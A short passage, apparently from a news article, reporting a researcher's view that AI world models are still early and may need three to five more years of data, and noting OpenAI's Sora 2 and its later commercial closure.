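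Wang doesn't expect this soon. He thinks world models are at an earlier stage than deep learning was in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and that enough data might accumulate in another three to five years. OpenAI kept the same long-term aim when it launched Sora 2, writing that systems for simulating the world would be critical for training AI that deeply understands it. The company later closed the product for commercial reasons, but researchers elsewhere have kept working towards that aim.
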